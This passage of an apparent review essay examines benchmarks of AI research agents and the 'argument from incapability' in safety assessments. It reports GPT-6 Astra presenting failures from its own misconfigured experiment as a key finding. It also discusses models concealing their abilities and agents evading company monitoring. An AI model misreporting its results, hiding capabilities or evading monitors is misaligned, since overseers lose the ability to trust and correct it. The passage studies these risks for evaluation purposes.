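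Benchmarks rarely reward an agent for questioning its data. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that BixBench3 inherits any errors in its source papers. An agent that corrected such an error could score lower than one that repeated it.

The benchmarks also usually leave out physical laboratory work. In the campaigns that Wen and Liu built, an agent that orders a measurement receives a recorded value or a model's prediction. In a real laboratory, a surprising reading may come from a spoiled sample or a faulty instrument, so someone has to check for these problems.

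A benchmark agent rarely has to decide whether its result is good enough to use. Under a simple pass rule, a wrong answer and no answer both score zero, so the agent loses nothing by submitting a doubtful result. In a laboratory, other people may build on a doubtful result.

### The same project with fewer instructions

*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) measures how much agents depend on instructions about method. It contains 60 research projects in 11 fields. Each project has four versions with the same objective, data, required outputs and grading. In one project, the agent must predict how a two-dimensional system changes over time. The fullest version gives the governing equation and the steps for solving it numerically. The second describes only the type of equation and suitable numerical approaches. The third gives no advice on method, so the agent must work out the equation from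 the data. The fourth adds plausible but irrelevant information.

| What the agent receives | Average of 18 configurations | GPT-5.6 Sol (highest effort) | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method, steps and parameter choices | 50.91 | 71.78 | 72.29 |
| Method only | 29.10 | 49.57 | 45.80 |
| No advice on method | 26.62 | 51.60 | 40.70 |
| No advice, plus irrelevant information | 26.99 | 50.41 | 42.39 |

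These are average scores out of 100 with partial credit, not solve rates.

About nine tenths of the fall from 50.91 to 26.62 came when the agents were no longer given the detailed steps. Withholding the name of the method as well accounted for only another 2.5 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents have more trouble turning a method into a working procedure than choosing the method. That may hold only for projects like these, which come from existing scientific sources. If a problem has a standard method, a model may recognize it without being told, but new research may not have one.

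The grading could also explain some of the fall. An agent with the full instructions uses the same parameters as the reference solution, so its numbers should be close to the reference. An agent without them might make other reasonable choices and lose marks. Koch and colleagues avoided this problem by prescribing the method. The reviewers of ASI-Bench checked the scoring of every project, but testing this explanation fairly would require human experts to attempt the projects without the steps.

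The two leading models scored almost the same with full instructions, but GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 points ahead without advice on method. A benchmark that supplied the method would not have shown this difference. Opus 5 was run only once, and the other configurations were run three times. With more compute, GPT-5.6 Sol's score without advice also rose, from 40.86 at its second-highest effort setting to 51.60 at its highest.

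### Why rare successes are enough in mathematics

Low solve rates may seem to conflict with AI's achievements in mathematics in autumn 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model had already helped to solve long-open problems by the time OpenAI introduced it. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, cite a prompt OpenAI used for a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture says that in every network that stays connected when any one link is removed, one can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice.

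A mathematician can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. On the 40 formerly open problems in OpenFrontiers, the best agent without web access solved seven, or 17.5%. Each solution was a complete proof that a computer had verified, so it was valid regardless of the agent's 33 failures.

If an agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 299 independent attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one success. But someone then has to find the one good answer among the bad ones. Suppose that each answer is correct with probability $p$, and that a checker rejects a correct answer with probability $a$ and accepts an incorrect one with probability $c$. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

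$$\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)\,c}.$$

For a program that verifies formal proofs, $c$ is practically zero, so nearly every accepted proof is correct, however small $p$ is. If $p$ is 1%, $c$ is 5%, and the checker never rejects a correct answer, only 17% of the accepted answers are correct. With no checker, every answer is accepted, and the share that is correct is $p$.

An unsupervised agent in biology or chemistry is often close to that last case, because checking a conclusion can take a new experiment. The agent therefore needs a high chance of being right on every attempt (a high pass^k). For a mathematician with a proof checker, a high chance that at least one attempt is right (a high pass@k) can be enough.

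People also chose which open problems to work on, and a published proof may not include the number of failed attempts. Du and Chung observe that AI has succeeded mostly where progress is easy to measure or where people have closely prescribed the research process.

### Rediscovering published findings

Du and Chung tested more open-ended research. They gave agents the main question and experimental set-up from each of three recent conference papers on neural networks, but withheld the findings and disabled web access. They had already divided each paper's results into 10 to 12 findings, and counted a finding as recovered if the agents' final report stated something substantially similar and gave evidence for it.

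The agents worked in Station, a simulated research community. Six agents, based on three different models, choose their own directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. Another agent supervises them and makes them stick to a proposed direction for a set time. Periodically, the software prompts each agent to reconsider whether human researchers would find its work important. Du and Chung compared Station with two other systems, which had the same total time for experiments.

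| Question | Station | Codex with several agents | AI Scientist-v2 (three models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a network trained to play a box-pushing game form plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simpler underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do recurrent networks remember and forget? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

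Rediscovery tasks require agents to think of the follow-up questions themselves, which most benchmarks don't. The answer key still consists of results that scientists considered worth publishing, but a sound discovery gets no credit if it isn't in the original paper. The score therefore measures agreement with one group of scientists as well as skill.

The paper on planning appeared in 2025, early enough that the models may have seen it in training, and remembering it could have helped them. But the other two systems used some of the same models and recovered at most a fifth of the paper's findings, so memory alone can't explain Station's result.

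Station's agents were weaker at deciding what matters. An author of the planning paper rated 24 of their proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them 1 or 2 points out of 5, mostly for dwelling on minor details. That percentage doesn't apply to all their proposals, because the sample left out the ones that matched the paper. In the project on memory, agents often worked on improving the networks' performance, which has a clear score, instead of explaining how the networks forget. Du and Chung compare this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

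The software around the agents did some of the work of a human supervisor. Without the supervising agent and the prompts to reflect, recovery on the planning task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. No one intervened during the runs, but people had written rules to stop the agents from giving up on hard questions too early.

Two further projects had no original paper to match. In one, the agents studied how a language model can pass on a trait, such as a preference for cats, through seemingly unrelated training data. They found that the trait transferred best when the add-on matrices used for training had an intermediate *rank*, a measure of their size. Human researchers reported the same pattern after the agents' training cutoff. The agents also restored the transfer at a high rank by training only the network's early layers, a result Du and Chung believe is new.

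These are real discoveries, but people screened the agents' reports for interesting findings and validated the promising ones. By the definition above, the agents did the research autonomously only up to that point. Because of the screening, readers also can't tell how many other findings were wrong or trivial. Lawrence Feng reports in a July 2026 post, which Du and Chung cite, that transfer happens at every rank with the right learning rate and enough data, so even the pattern with rank may depend on the training settings.

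### When the score is high

Agents that score high on a benchmark can still need supervision. On the corrected version of CORE-Bench, where agents rerun the code behind published papers, the best agent passed every task. To test whether agents' confidence matched their accuracy, Nadgir and colleagues then ran five agents on the benchmark five more times and asked them after each task how confident they were. The agents passed 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 32.1%.

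No agent's confidence appeared to separate right from wrong answers better than chance. Confidence followed the number of commands that had failed during the task, which had no correlation with success. A laboratory that gave such an agent 100 similar papers could expect about seven wrong results. Because the agent's confidence would not help identify them, the laboratory would have to check all 100 or accept the errors.

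Nadgir and colleagues also watched people work with an agent on 20 papers outside the benchmark. In 19 of 25 sessions, the agent did everything after the initial set-up by itself. In the other six, people gave help ranging from a small suggestion to complete redirection. Some of those six might have succeeded without help, because the instructions told the agent to ask for it after two or three failed attempts at a problem. These papers had no verified answers, so the 19 sessions without help did not necessarily end in correct results.

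The agent was useful in either case, since sessions without one took 2.11 times as long and five of those 25 reached the three-hour limit. An agent can therefore save a scientist about half the time on a task even if it can't replace the scientist.

Tasks without an answer key show more of what agents lack. The research organization Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and grades the results by hand against the standard for its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard on any task. On average, Claude Fable 5.2 met about 82% of the requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled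 to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they are poor judges of when a result is good enough.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from the previous round. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A person had to catch this error, which is the one this kind of evaluation most needs to avoid.

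Agents that average 65% can't necessarily take over 65% of the work. Every output would have needed revision or rejection, and Hong and colleagues suggest that agents may meet the easier requirements first. The average also leaves out making basic charts, a task that Epoch now partly automates. Epoch removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 made acceptable charts on the first try most of the time.

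### Too incapable to cause harm?

AI safety evaluators sometimes want a low solve rate. Their reasoning, called the *argument from incapability*, is that a model can't cause a harm that requires an ability it lacks, whatever the model's goals or its user's intentions.

An October 2026 assessment of Anthropic's models relied heavily on this argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that conclusion for the evaluation organization METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called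 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their view of the models' limits also depended on the company's evidence.

A low solve rate supports the argument only under certain conditions:

1. The tasks are sound. A broken task produces a failure whatever the model can do, and here the failure would look like safety.
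2. Elicitation is strong. GPT-5.4 reproduced 51% of papers in one scaffold and 95% in another, and someone misusing a model would look for the better one. The model must also not be hiding its abilities. Anthropic lists the possibility of stronger covert capabilities than it believes among the limitations of its analysis.
3. Budgets are ample. The test has to allow at least as much time, computation and experimentation as the harmful activity would.
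4. The tasks are easier than the harmful activity, or are steps that it can't do without. Failing at something harder is no evidence of safety.
5. There is a margin for later improvement, including better scaffolds for the same model.

The number of attempts also matters. If an agent fails 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be 14%, as calculated earlier, which would give it a 95% chance of at least one success in another 20 attempts. More generally, after $n$ failures we can't rule out a success rate at which at least one of $n$ more attempts would probably succeed. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program can fail hundreds of times unnoticed, so a low solve rate offers little protection. An agent that has to evade monitoring inside a company may be caught at its first mistake, so it would need to be reliable.

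Failure under a strict pass rule also doesn't show that a model can't help a person cause harm. An agent that completes all but one part of a task would score zero, but someone with the relevant knowledge could supply the missing part. The halved working time in the CORE-Bench study shows how much an agent can contribute when a person corrects it. The argument from incapability is therefore stronger for harms that a model would have to cause alone.

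As models improve, the fourth condition becomes harder to meet, because evaluators run out of suitable tasks that the models still fail. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities from these tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The evidence included a more open-ended research task, in which the model made poor choices about which measures of success and information to prioritize. Such observations are useful but require more judgment than a solve rate does.

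Evidence that arrives after a model's release can partly make up for gaps in the earlier evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating AI research. It found the original evidence too weak on its own, but agreed with the conclusion because later evidence showed that the model could not do such research in key areas. Such evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

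The margin can disappear quickly. On the research workflows of Terminal-Bench-Science, OpenAI's models gained 2 logistic units in eight weeks. If a model passed 2% of the tasks that a harmful activity requires, one gain of that size would raise its pass rate to 13%, and a second would raise it to 53%. Some gains have been much larger. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and OpenAI reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

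According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.
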